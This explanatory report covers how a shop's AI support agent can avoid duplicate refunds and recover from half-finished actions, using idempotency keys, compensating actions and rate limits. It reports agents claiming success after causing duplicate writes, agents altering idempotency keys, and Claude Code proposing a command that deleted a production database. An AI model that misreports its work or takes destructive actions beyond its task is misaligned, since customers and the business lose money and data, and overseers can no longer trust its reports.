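Sometimes a tool call gets no reply, not even an error message. Suppose order 5521 came to $120, one $40 item went missing, and the agent requests a $40 refund. The harness gets no reply for 30 seconds and reports a timeout. The agent should check the order before trying again, as a clerk would if the payment page froze. But checking doesn't always show whether a retry is safe, because the first request may still be on its way.

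### What a timeout can mean

| What happened | First 30 seconds | What a lookup shows at 40 seconds | Later | Refunds if the agent sends a second request at 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed | The network loses the request | No refund | Nothing | One |
| Executed, reply lost | The service pays $40, but its reply gets lost | One refund | Nothing | Two |
| Still in flight | The request waits in a queue | No refund | The service pays $40 at 90 seconds | Two |
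| Delivered twice | The network delivers two copies, and the service pays both and reports success | Two refunds, but the agent has no reason to look | Nothing | Two already, without a second request |

The agent receives the same timeout in the first three cases. Agent libOS, Zhang's system that limits permissions by task, therefore never treats a timeout or a missing reply as evidence that nothing happened. In the fourth case there is no timeout. Some networks deliver a request twice because their designers preferred an occasional repeat to a lost message.

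The shop's three write actions differ in how much harm a repeat does. Replacing an address is idempotent, since entering the same new address twice has the same result as entering it once. A delayed request can still overwrite a correction the customer made in the meantime, which is another reason for the version check. A second email annoys the customer. A second $40 refund costs the shop $40, and the payment service would accept it because $80 of the order has not yet been refunded.

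### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key makes a repeated refund as harmless as a repeated address change:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key, such as a long random string, and saves it with the details of the refund.
2. The harness sends the refund request with the key attached.
3. The payment service searches its records for the key and doesn't find it. It stores the key, pays the $40 and stores its reply.
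4. The reply gets lost. The harness waits a little and sends the same request with the same key.
5. The payment service finds the key. It pays nothing and returns the stored reply.

If the first request is still in transit at step 4, the service carries out whichever copy arrives first and ignores the other. If the network delivers a request twice, both copies carry the same key, so the service pays only once.

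Stripe, a payment company, stores the first reply for each key even if that reply is a server error, so repeating the request returns the same error. An agent might then try a new key, which would be safe only after checking that no money had moved. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* adds that the company rejects a reused key if the request's details have changed. Shopify, which runs online shops, at first made keys optional for refunds. Shopify's *Making idempotency mandatory for inventory adjustments and refund mutations* (2025) announced that refund requests must include a key starting with the April 2026 version of its API.

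The first attempt has to include the key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that adding a key only to the retry doesn't prevent a duplicate, because the service can't match the retry to a first attempt that had no key.

A key also doesn't show whether the refund happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted agents' actions at chosen moments to compare several designs. In 200 trials with crashes and replays, simpler designs repeated the action 117 times, while a design with keys, a saved record of each action and a check after every crash never did. Removing only the check still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. Before the agent emails the customer, the shop's harness should therefore resend the request with its old key or look up the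 refund.

### The LIMBO experiments

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Jiapeng Li of Microsoft built LIMBO, a simulated company with six services: billing, email, support tickets, social media, a database and software deployment. Li gave agents ordinary jobs, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance department. During each job, LIMBO could inject one of twelve faults at a chosen tool call. Li tested nine models from five companies in 25,930 episodes.

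LIMBO's software graded each episode using a ledger it kept of every effect. This mattered because agents usually reported success even after causing a duplicate. An episode counted as an exactly-once success if every required action happened, none happened too many times, and the agent damaged nothing else.

| Fault | Episodes with a duplicate: six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
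| The service executed the request, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service executed the request but reported an internal error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

When only the reply was missing, the frontier models did well because they checked whether the action had gone through before repeating it. Checking failed when the request was still in flight. In one episode, a LinkedIn post timed out, and Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list of recent posts, found nothing and posted again. The original appeared 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating an in-flight request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited out the lookup page's documented delay, which doesn't indicate how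 long the request itself might take.

Better models fix part of this problem. When a lookup could reveal what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates in Li's analysis. GPT-6 Astra duplicated only 25% of in-flight writes, compared with 65% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In the LinkedIn episode, GPT-6 Astra asked the simulated human operator for help. Asking for help avoids the duplicate, but the model hasn't finished the job itself. When requests were delivered twice, all eight models had a duplicate rate of 74% or 75%, because the agent saw only an ordinary success message. The remaining quarter were presumably writes that carried a key or did no harm when repeated. Across these two faults, the model accounted for 8% of the explained variation, and the tool's contract, including whether it accepted a key, accounted for 81%.

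Originally, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Li then let every such write accept a key and changed nothing else. Four models attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, and their duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When the harness also added keys itself and checked before retrying, exactly-once success reached 99%.

Many client libraries, the ready-made code through which programs call a service, automatically resend requests that time out. When Li added automatic retries without keys, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the write before the model could check anything. Automatic retries are safe if every attempt carries the same key, and Stripe's libraries can generate keys and retry on their own, according to its *Advanced error handling*. Engineers at the shop should find out what each library does and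 turn off automatic retries for any write sent without a key. Where retries stay on, lengthening the pause between attempts keeps them from overloading the service.

Every LIMBO task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate across six models rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for in-flight requests. LIMBO's main results may therefore understate the duplicate rate for agents without such an instruction. Customers don't include this request in their tickets, so the shop should put it in the agent's general instructions.

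These figures greatly overestimate how often duplicates happen in everyday use, because each one counts only episodes in which the fault occurred. The study can't show how often real payment services lose a reply or deliver a request twice, because its services were simulated. Its jobs came from only twelve templates, and Li accessed all the models through one gateway with default settings. After registering the original plan, Li added the test of keys on every write. Still, the reduction is large, and there is a simple reason to expect it elsewhere.

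### Why checking isn't enough and a key is

Li proves that no agent can guarantee a single execution by checking alone unless it has an upper limit on how long a request can stay in flight. The proof compares a refund request that the network has lost for good with one that will take effect after a long delay.

Suppose the agent follows a rule that always completes the refund within an hour when the original request is lost. To do this, the agent has to send a second request within that hour. In the second situation, where the original request is delayed by two hours, every lookup in the first hour also shows no refund. The agent has the same information, so it also sends a second request here. When the original takes effect, the customer has $80.

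Extending the hour to a day doesn't help, because a two-day delay would cause the same failure. A more intelligent model doesn't help either, because the information that would distinguish the two situations isn't available to the agent yet. The agent can avoid the duplicate by never sending a second request, but then a customer whose request was lost gets nothing.

If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can check safely once this much time has passed since it sent the request:

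safe wait = longest time in flight + longest delay before a lookup shows the result

A key ensures exactly one refund, provided that the service keeps the key on record and eventually answers. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a late original and any copy the network made. The service acts on each key at most once, so there is at most one refund. The harness resends the request until it gets an answer, so there is at least one.

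Li measured how long the wait can be when there is no key. Every in-flight request took effect after 90 seconds in one set of trials, but the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours in another.

| Method | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, varied delays | Average length of an episode with varied delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
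| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting worked better than keys when the delay was short and predictable, because agents sometimes sent the first attempt without a key. With varied delays, even an hour's wait was too short for 18% of the requests. Li chose the range of delays, so the 84% wouldn't carry over to a real payment service. A customer can easily wait 50 minutes for a refund, so the duplicates that remain after the wait are a bigger problem for the shop than the wait itself.

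### Choosing the key

An idempotency key works only if all attempts at one refund share a key that no other refund uses. This is easy to arrange in software that a person operates. Shopify's *Adding idempotency for inventory adjustments and refund mutations* suggests generating a new key whenever a page loads and after each successful operation. An agent has no page to load, so engineers have to decide what counts as the same refund.

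| The key comes from | Same key if the model rewords the request? | Different keys for two genuine refunds? | Same key after a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Only if the model repeats it | Usually | Only if the model can still read it |
| The request's content | No | Not if the details match | Yes, if the key includes no time |
| The agent's run and step | Yes | Yes | Only if the harness saved both numbers |
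| A saved record of the intended refund | Yes | Yes, if the record identifies the item | Yes |

Letting the model choose the key works with some models and fails with others. In LIMBO, agents that repeated an in-flight request with its original key never caused a duplicate in 432 attempts. In two other attempts, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and caused a duplicate both times. Smaller models seem less dependable. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) replayed 17 recorded tasks up to the point where an error had stopped the original agent's code. They then had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, take over. Forcing every write to carry an identifier didn't measurably reduce harm, because the model invented a new identifier when it repeated an action. They also cite an experiment in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

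A model can also use the wrong key because it appears in nearby text. Liu and colleagues told models that a call had timed out, gave them its original key and sometimes showed them a second, useless one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in all 40 trials when it was the only one, but in 10 of 40 when the prompt also showed a second key described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The trials covered only four software tasks. Harness code can attach the right key so that the model doesn't have to choose.

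Software could instead calculate the key from the request's content. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combine the agent's name, the action, its inputs and the current time period into a short code called a hash. If the inputs include an email and the model changes one word on the second attempt, the hash changes, and the customer gets both versions. The key also changes if a new time period begins before the retry.

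Two separate actions can also have the same content. If two $40 items are missing from order 5521, the two refunds may have identical inputs. The service would then answer the second request with its stored reply to the first, and the agent would see a success message while the customer was still owed $40. Trofimov and Novikov found that, in recorded tasks, a key based on content would have matched 85% of the duplicated writes, but also at least 250 writes that the tasks required, such as putting a product back into a cart after emptying it.

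*Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents* recommends building the idempotency key from the agent's run, the step and the tool's name, and never from anything the model wrote. A retry then gets the same key even if the model words the request differently. But if the harness crashes and restarts the ticket as a new run, the refund gets a new key, so the run and step numbers have to be kept in storage that survives the crash. Even then, a customer who writes two tickets about the same missing item starts two runs and could receive two refunds.

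The shop can more safely pin one key to each intended action. When the model requests a refund, the refund tool looks for a saved refund record for that item in that order. If there is none, the tool creates one with a random key, in a single database step so that two simultaneous calls can't both create a record. If a record exists, the tool attaches that record's key to the request, even if the model supplied a different one. Li recommends this kind of pinning because it prevents a model from defeating the protection by changing the key.

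Other designs use the same idea. Pan and Hou's tool descriptions have a field for the inputs that form the key, so the key can exclude text that the model might reword. Purple Dot, which handles pre-orders for shops, asks for a key that is unique to each refund and suggests a return number or a support ticket number. A ticket number works only if each ticket leads to a single refund. In an example from *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking AI-generated workflows, an agent tries to charge a hotel deposit again under a new key. The system refuses because it has already handled that deposit.

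Pinning requires the shop to define its intended actions well. If the first attempt was for $40 and the second is for $35, the change may be a correction or a new error. The payment service will probably reject the changed request. The tool should then send the case to a clerk without creating a new key.

### When the service deletes the key

Services don't keep keys forever. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and Stripe then treats a request with that key as new. Keys at Lead Bank expire after 48 hours. The shop has to make sure that:

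key lifetime > longest time between the first attempt and the last retry

Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, explains why companies rarely compare the key's lifetime with the longest delay before a retry. The lifetime is in the payment provider's documentation, but the delay depends on settings scattered across several files and on how long a program might stay down before somebody restarts it. Sharma wrote software that adds up these delays, then tested some of its warnings by killing a real payment program after a charge and restarting it later. The program sent the same key both times, but the simulated provider had deleted it in the meantime and charged again. When the provider kept the key, it charged only once.

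If the shop's harness fails at 6 p.m. on Friday and an engineer restarts it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed, which is too long to rely on either company's keys. Stripe advises retrying with the same key for up to 24 hours, then stopping to find out what happened. The harness should store the time of the first attempt and not resend automatically after that limit.

Until the shop has an answer, it should count the $40 as spent. If the agent may refund up to $100 on a ticket, it has $60 left while the first request is unresolved. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a proposed control system for company agents, has a rule against automatically restoring an allowance after an unknown outcome. The rule is sensible but untested, because KedgeFlow's designers have not yet built the full recovery process.

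### Services that don't accept keys

Many services don't offer idempotency keys. *Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents* names Gmail, Slack and the ticket system Jira among them. The Model Context Protocol's "idempotent" label doesn't solve this because, as Trofimov and Novikov note, it supplies no key for a tool that needs one. The protocol also has an experimental feature that returns a reference number the agent can use to ask about progress, but this doesn't help if the reply containing the number is lost.

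Liu and colleagues give a precise rule for when a retry is justified. Either the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key will have no further effect, or every explanation that fits the evidence is one in which the first attempt has ended without doing anything. A retry that breaks this rule is still a mistake even if it happens to cause no harm. For a service without keys, the shop's harness could apply the rule like this:

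1. If the service clearly refused the request, for example because of an invalid input or a rate limit, correct the problem or wait, then try again. An internal error doesn't count as a clear refusal.
2. Otherwise, look up the result. If the action took effect, record it and don't repeat it.
3. If the lookup shows nothing and the service publishes a maximum processing time, wait for the full safe wait and look again. If there is still nothing, send the request once more.
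4. If the service publishes no maximum, or has no reliable lookup, hold the action and pass it to a clerk. The agent can continue with other tickets.

The lookup has to examine the whole result. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of an invoice entry that lacks its amount, which would pass a check that only looks for the entry. Their software lets a check return "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no". But in their published procedure, an outcome that is still unknown after the last attempt becomes a "failure". At the shop, this could lead the agent to tell a customer that no refund had gone out when one had.

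Step 4 matters because agents trust lookups too much. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated 31% of writes when the lookup page lagged behind, but only 13% when there was no lookup. Without a lookup, they asked the operator for help in 87% of cases, but when the page lagged, they acted on what it showed. The comparison somewhat favors having no lookup, because the simulated operator always answered truthfully and could see what had happened, while a real clerk may need to phone the payment company to find out.

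A safeguard can discourage caution in the same way. Li tested a software guard in the harness, which notified models that it would check any identical retry before allowing it. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of in-flight cases instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the guard couldn't detect in-flight requests either. The guard helped the weakest of the four models tested, raising its exactly-once success from 59% to 76%. The shop's harness should therefore report that the outcome is unknown without suggesting that something else will resolve it.

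When there is no key, engineers sometimes have the harness keep a list of completed actions and check it before each write. The list catches most repeats, but if the harness crashes after sending an email and before adding it to the list, it will send the email again. A variation called an outbox saves the request first and has a simple program deliver it, so the model can't reword anything between attempts, but that program can also crash between sending the request and recording that it was sent. Both methods reduce duplicates, but neither can guarantee that an action happens only once without the service's help.

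The four steps also start only when something appears to have gone wrong, so they can't catch a request that the network delivered twice. The shop can find duplicate refunds by comparing the payments that left its account with the refunds it intended, and it then has to decide how to recover the money.

For the confirmation email, the agent can wait a few minutes and check the sent folder. If the agent still can't tell whether the email went out, sending it again may be better than taking up a clerk's time, since a second copy does little harm. The shop should decide this in advance for each kind of message, because emailing a discount code twice could cost money.

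### Harm that isn't a repeat

Preventing duplicates doesn't make every recovery safe. Trofimov and Novikov studied agents that wrote code to use simulated shopping, mail and other apps, and looked at what the agents did after an error stopped the code partway through. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's next actions left something wrong at the end. Adjusted for how they chose the sample, the rate is about one in four.

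Twenty of the 30 cases were duplicates. In the other ten, the agent deleted something unrelated to the task or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A key can't reliably prevent such errors, because the harmful action may be the first of its kind. Most of the cases came from older or smaller models and from a single simulated shopping app, so the rate may be lower for current models. The shop can guard against such harm by limiting what the agent may do after a failure. If the address change succeeded and the refund timed out, the harness should let the agent resolve the refund and send the email, and refuse any other change to the customer's account.

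## Undoing the effects of a task that fails halfway

Suppose the agent replaces a customer's address and refunds $40 for a missing parcel, and then the email service rejects the confirmation. The customer has her money but hasn't been told about it. Or suppose all three steps succeed, and an hour later a clerk learns that the parcel did arrive. The refund was a mistake, but the new address was right.

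Software offers three remedies. The shop can restore a saved state, which returns files and records to how they were before the task began, but this works only on systems the shop controls. It can hold back all money and email until the whole task has passed a check. Once a refund or an email has gone out, the shop can only compensate by taking a new action that offsets the old one.

### What a database can undo by itself

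A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Gray (1981) called this property atomicity and included two others in the definition, consistency (the change is a correct one) and durability (the effects survive failures). If the shop moves $40 of store credit between two accounts and the database crashes after subtracting the money from one, the database uses its log to put the money back.

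This protection covers only the shop's database. The payment service and the email service keep their own records, and the database can't reverse a payment recorded there. Separate systems can coordinate their changes through a protocol called two-phase commit, in which a coordinator first gets a guarantee from every system that it can complete its part and only then tells them all to do so. Every system has to support the protocol, and ordinary web services and mail servers don't, as Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues note in *Atomix* (2026).

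Long tasks are another obstacle because databases usually lock the records that a transaction uses until it ends. If the agent asked a customer a question in the middle of a transaction, her record could stay locked until she replied. Gray listed transactions that last for days or months among the problems that needed further study.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long task into short transactions, each of which finishes and releases its records before the next begins. They call such a task a saga. Each step T has a compensating action C, and the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

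T1, T2, …, Tn

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Either every step succeeds, or the system stops after some step j and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. The support agent's task would look like this:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| T1: replace the address | C1: put the old address back, if the record still contains the one the agent wrote | A parcel on its way to the wrong house |
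| T2: refund $40 | C2: cancel the refund if the payment service hasn't paid it yet, or else ask the customer to return the money | A customer who refuses |
| T3: email the customer | C3: send a correction | A customer who has read both emails and trusts neither |

The order of undoing steps matters because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If the agent opens a store-credit account and then puts $40 in it, the shop has to remove the credit before it can close the account.

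If the shop discovers after all three steps that the refund was a mistake, it could run C3, C2 and C1. But C1 would restore the customer's old address, even though the customer has moved. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only the effects that must be kept or undone together. The refund and the sentence announcing it belong together, but the address change doesn't depend on either. The shop should therefore make the address change a separate task with its own confirmation, so that undoing the refund doesn't undo the address change.

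If the email fails, the harness should carry out the missing step rather than compensate for the completed ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem call the first approach forward recovery and the second backward recovery. A mail server outage is no reason to cancel a correct refund, so the harness should keep trying to send the email and pass it to a clerk if that fails.

Compensating is different from restoring the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a program cancels an airline booking by subtracting one from the current number of reserved seats. Writing back the old number would leave out any bookings made in the meantime. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* states the general principle that compensation should undo a transaction without undoing later transactions that built on it. C1 in the table therefore first checks what the record contains, so that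 it can't erase a clerk's later correction.

A database can undo a transaction from its log alone, but a saga needs the program code for each compensation, and that code has to survive a crash. So before the agent changes an address, for example, the harness should save the old address and the name of the compensating action. In Trofimov and Novikov's study, when the model instead worked out a repair after the failure, about one in four recoveries left something wrong.

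The harness also has to confirm that a step happened before compensating for it. If the refund request timed out and the harness skips this check, the shop might ask a customer to return $40 she never received. Compensating actions can time out too, so they need their own idempotency keys.

### Holding effects back

Compensation for an email is so weak that it is better not to send the email until the rest of the task has succeeded. Atomix, the system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, does this with a small piece of code around each tool, called an adapter. The adapter declares which records the tool touches and which class its effect belongs to:

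| Class | Example at the shop | When the effect happens | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Replacing an address | Immediately | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable | Writing a report to a local file | When the task commits | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | When the task commits | Atomix never sends it |

Committing a task makes its effects final. When the agent asks to send an email, Atomix stores the request and replies that the email is queued. Once all the agent's calls have returned, the harness seals the task so that nothing more can be added to it. Atomix then waits until no earlier task can still change the same records, runs any extra checks the developers have added, and releases the email.

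Waiting for earlier tasks matters when several agents share a queue. For example, one agent might be cancelling an order while another changes its delivery address. In 100 simulated runs with four agents working on the same order, locking the order only during each call allowed about five conflicting changes per run. Atomix and two simpler methods allowed none, but one of the simpler methods made agents wait and the other rejected some of their work.

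A refund belongs in the irreversible class, because only the customer can pay it back. Even if the shop holds back both the refund and the email, it can't guarantee that either both go out or neither does. Atomix sends such effects one after another, and if a later one keeps failing, it records which ones went out. The refund should go first, because a missing email is easier to fix than an email about a refund that never happened.

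Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on τ-bench retail, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, using GPT-4.1. When each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, the highest rate tested, the agent with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Six other methods, including saga-style compensation, completed 0% to 7%. A seventh, which saves the agent's progress and replays the task from there after a failure, completed 16 of 30, effectively a tie with Atomix. The researchers wrote their own simplified versions of all the competing methods, and real services fail far less than 30% of the time, so the results don't predict how a commercial product would perform.

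A second experiment showed a difference between Atomix and the replay method. Its tasks were designed to fail, for one of five reasons, after the agent had asked to send an email. The measure was how many emails went out anyway.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
| Saving progress and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

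All of these methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods that hold emails back also scored zero, though they needed more code for each tool. The experiment is therefore good evidence for delaying emails but weaker evidence for Atomix in particular.

The last row shows that Atomix can help only if the shop has labeled its tools correctly. If an engineer marks the email tool as reversible, Atomix sends each email immediately and can't recall it. An adapter that lists too few records causes similar problems, and Atomix can't control a call that bypasses the adapters.

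### Checking the whole task before release

Chen and colleagues' Cordon holds back local changes as well as outside effects. The agent works on a shadow copy of the files, where only it can see its changes. Messages and other requests to outside services wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce each file or message. When the task ends, Cordon checks the changes and requests together, then releases or discards them all.

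Checking the whole task exposes problems that don't show up in any single call. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command in a folder where it had permission to delete files. A sandbox, which limits where a command can act, would have allowed it. Cordon detected that the command had deleted more files than the rules allowed in one task, and discarded the deletions before they affected the original files.

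Chen and colleagues wrote 45 risky workflows, some of them in customer support, and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The same researchers designed the workflows, the rules and the imitations of existing defences, so the perfect score shows that Cordon can work but not how often it would catch an unfamiliar problem. Cordon doesn't seem to obstruct ordinary work. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it, a difference the researchers treat as noise.

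Like Atomix, Cordon needs developers to declare what each tool reads, changes and sends. It relies less on those declarations when an agent runs a command on files, because it compares the files before and after and blocks network access by default. It can't inspect another company's service this way, so if the shop declared a tool as a lookup when it also sent emails, Cordon would probably let the emails be sent.

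Neither system can determine whether a customer is owed $40. Cordon's rules cover problems such as leaked secrets and mass deletions, and Atomix leaves judgements about meaning to checks that developers add. The shop would therefore have to write its own check. Before releasing a refund, the shop could compare the item, amount and customer with the order, and confirm that the carrier hasn't since reported a delivery. If the shop checks nothing during the delay, a wrong refund will still go out, only later.

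### Going back to a saved state

Work that stays in files is easier to undo. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) describes a data analysis agent that works in short cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. If validation fails, the system discards the cycle's changes, removes the failed attempt from the agent's memory and retries, at most twice.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the new system scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0% when both ran on the model Qwen3.5. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. In one subject area, leaving failed attempts in the files and the agent's memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%, which suggests that agents do worse when they can see the remains of their own mistakes.

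The design also calls for compensating for outside actions, but the experiments included no refunds or emails, so they didn't test whether the system would classify such tools correctly. The system's validation relies partly on a small model's confidence in the code, so a convincing error could pass. The method of forgetting failures doesn't transfer to the shop either. An agent can safely forget a badly drawn chart, but if it forgets a refund that timed out, it may issue another.

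Many programmers rely on Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, to undo an agent's changes. Chen and colleagues ran 15 trials in which software tried to clean up an agent's unwanted changes. Git's two usual commands for going back left 73 differences in a typical trial, and the agent could not resume its work in any trial. Adding a command that deletes stray files let the agent resume in 12 trials, while Cordon succeeded in all 15. Zhong and colleagues explain that Git tracks only selected files within a project and keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can also delete.

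### The deletion of DataTalks.Club's database

DataTalks.Club offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, wrote *How I Dropped Our Production Database* about losing the course platform on the evening of 26 February 2026, while he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases according to a written plan. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing what it has created.

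Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed laptops and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began creating everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. Terraform's list now included the live course platform. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list, as a simpler way to finish. He hadn't noticed the change of file and let the command run. It removed the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of students' work.

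The setup mistake on the new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion, had by itself only produced duplicates. The deletion became possible when the correct state file arrived during a cleanup. A person who had unpacked the file by hand would probably have known what "destroy" would do next, as Grigorev says in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

He wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But those backups had disappeared with the database. The UK's Ministry of Justice warns in a guide that AWS deletes a database's automated snapshots (saved copies) along with it, but keeps those made by hand. PocketOS lost its backups in much the same way two months later.

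AWS had kept a copy that customers couldn't see and Grigorev didn't know about. He paid for a better support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS restored the copy 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. In the meantime, he had rebuilt the servers and network fairly quickly because Terraform still had a written description of them. The students' work had no such description, so it could be recovered only from AWS's copy.

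Restoring a database can also cause an agent to repeat payments, a problem Grigorev didn't face because his platform sent no money. Suppose the shop lost its database at 11 p.m. and restored the copy from 2 a.m. It would lose 21 hours of address changes and refund records, including the saved records that prevent duplicate refunds. The payment service would already have made those refunds, so the agent could pay the same customers again. Before restarting the agent, the shop would have to import the day's refunds from the payment service.

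### How often recovery fails

In Zhong and colleagues' collection of public reports about coding agents and files, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable. The owners lost everything in 23% and part of their data in 17%. Repair took substantial effort in another 29% and was easy in only 31%. People are more likely to complain publicly about a permanent loss than about a file they quickly restored, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Backups cannot reverse some of the harm, such as a leaked password.

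There is little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that had relied on faulty stored information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. The survey isn't exhaustive, and it provides little evidence about what companies do privately. But it included a specific search for work on rollback, so it is unlikely to have missed a large body of it.

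### A checklist for the shop

- Keep a backup that the agent can't delete. Grigorev now exports his data every night to storage that doesn't depend on the database or on Terraform. The shop should also put its copy in a separate cloud account, because a credential with full rights over one account could delete both the database and the export.
- Test the restore. Every night, Grigorev's software builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. A count shows that the database opens. The shop could also look up a few known orders to see whether their contents are right.
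- Delay deletion. When the agent deletes a record, the tool can hide it and leave a separate program to erase it 30 days later. The agent should have no permission to run that program or shorten the wait.
- Delay sending. If 600 tickets arrive evenly over 24 hours and the agent wrongly refunds all of them, holding each refund for an hour keeps about 25 refunds, or $1,000, within reach when somebody notices. Emails can wait with the refunds they describe.
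- List what nobody can undo. The shop can start from the actions it has already graded as irreversible and add parcels that have left the warehouse. Each entry needs the name of the person who will deal with a mistake and the best available compensation, such as a correction email or a call to the carrier.

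## Limiting how fast and how much an agent can change

Holding refunds for an hour gives staff time to notice a mistake, but the loss also depends on how many refunds the agent can make before anyone notices. At ten minutes a ticket, a clerk can pay at most three wrong refunds in half an hour, or $120. A faulty agent that pays one a second would make 1,800 in the same half hour and lose $72,000. The shop therefore has to set a limit on how fast the agent can issue refunds and enforce it in software.

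### Protecting the service and capping the damage

Most existing rate limits protect a service from overload. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the limits Anthropic sets for each customer organization, which cover requests per minute and the amount of text going into and out of the models. Separate limits for its hosted agents allow 300 create requests and 600 read requests a minute. Because such limits depend mainly on how much traffic the servers can handle, a payment service that easily handles 100 requests a second could pay out $4,000 in wrong refunds every second without reaching its limit.

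To cap damage to the shop, a limit has to count what determines the size of the damage. That is the number of recipients for emails, the number of records for address changes (since one call may change many), and the amount of money for refunds. A limit of 25 refunds allows a loss of $1,000 if each is $40, but $100,000 if each is $4,000. Counting dollars also prevents the agent from evading the limit by splitting one large refund into 40 small ones.

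### The token bucket

Engineers often enforce a rate limit with a token bucket. The tokens are permits, unrelated to access tokens or the units of text that models process. The bucket holds at most B permits and gains r permits a minute until it is full. Each refund uses one permit, and when the bucket is empty, the next refund has to wait. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) proposes such a bucket for each agent's use of AI models, so that an agent can send a burst of requests up to the bucket's capacity.

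In a period of length D, the agent can use the permits already in the bucket, at most B, and those that arrive during the period, at most r × D:

most actions in time D = B + rD

Suppose the bucket holds 10 permits and gains 0.5 a minute, and a fault goes unnoticed for 30 minutes. The agent can make at most 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 refunds, so the loss is at most $1,000 instead of $72,000. If the bucket holds dollars instead of permits, with a capacity of $400 and a refill of $20 a minute, the limit over 30 minutes is still $1,000, whatever the size of each refund. A $4,000 refund can never pass, because the bucket never holds more than $400.

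A simpler method is to count refunds in each clock hour and start again from zero. With a limit of 25 an hour, the agent could pay 25 refunds at 10:59 and another 25 at 11:00. A token bucket avoids the reset, but it can also briefly exceed its refill rate. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026) proves that a program that uses at most L tokens in any 60 seconds is never refused by a bucket that holds L and refills at L per minute. But a program can also use more than L in 60 seconds without being refused, because a full bucket allows L at once and another L over the following minute. The shop should therefore calculate its possible loss from both B and r.

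### Choosing a limit from the loss the shop can bear

Turned round, the formula gives the limit:

B + rD ≤ acceptable loss ÷ cost of one action

If the shop can bear a loss of $400 and expects to notice a fault within 30 minutes, it can allow 10 refunds in that time. A bucket that holds 5 permits and gains 10 an hour would enforce that limit. If one ticket in five leads to a refund, the shop normally makes 120 refunds a day, or 5 an hour, so the limit allows twice the usual rate.

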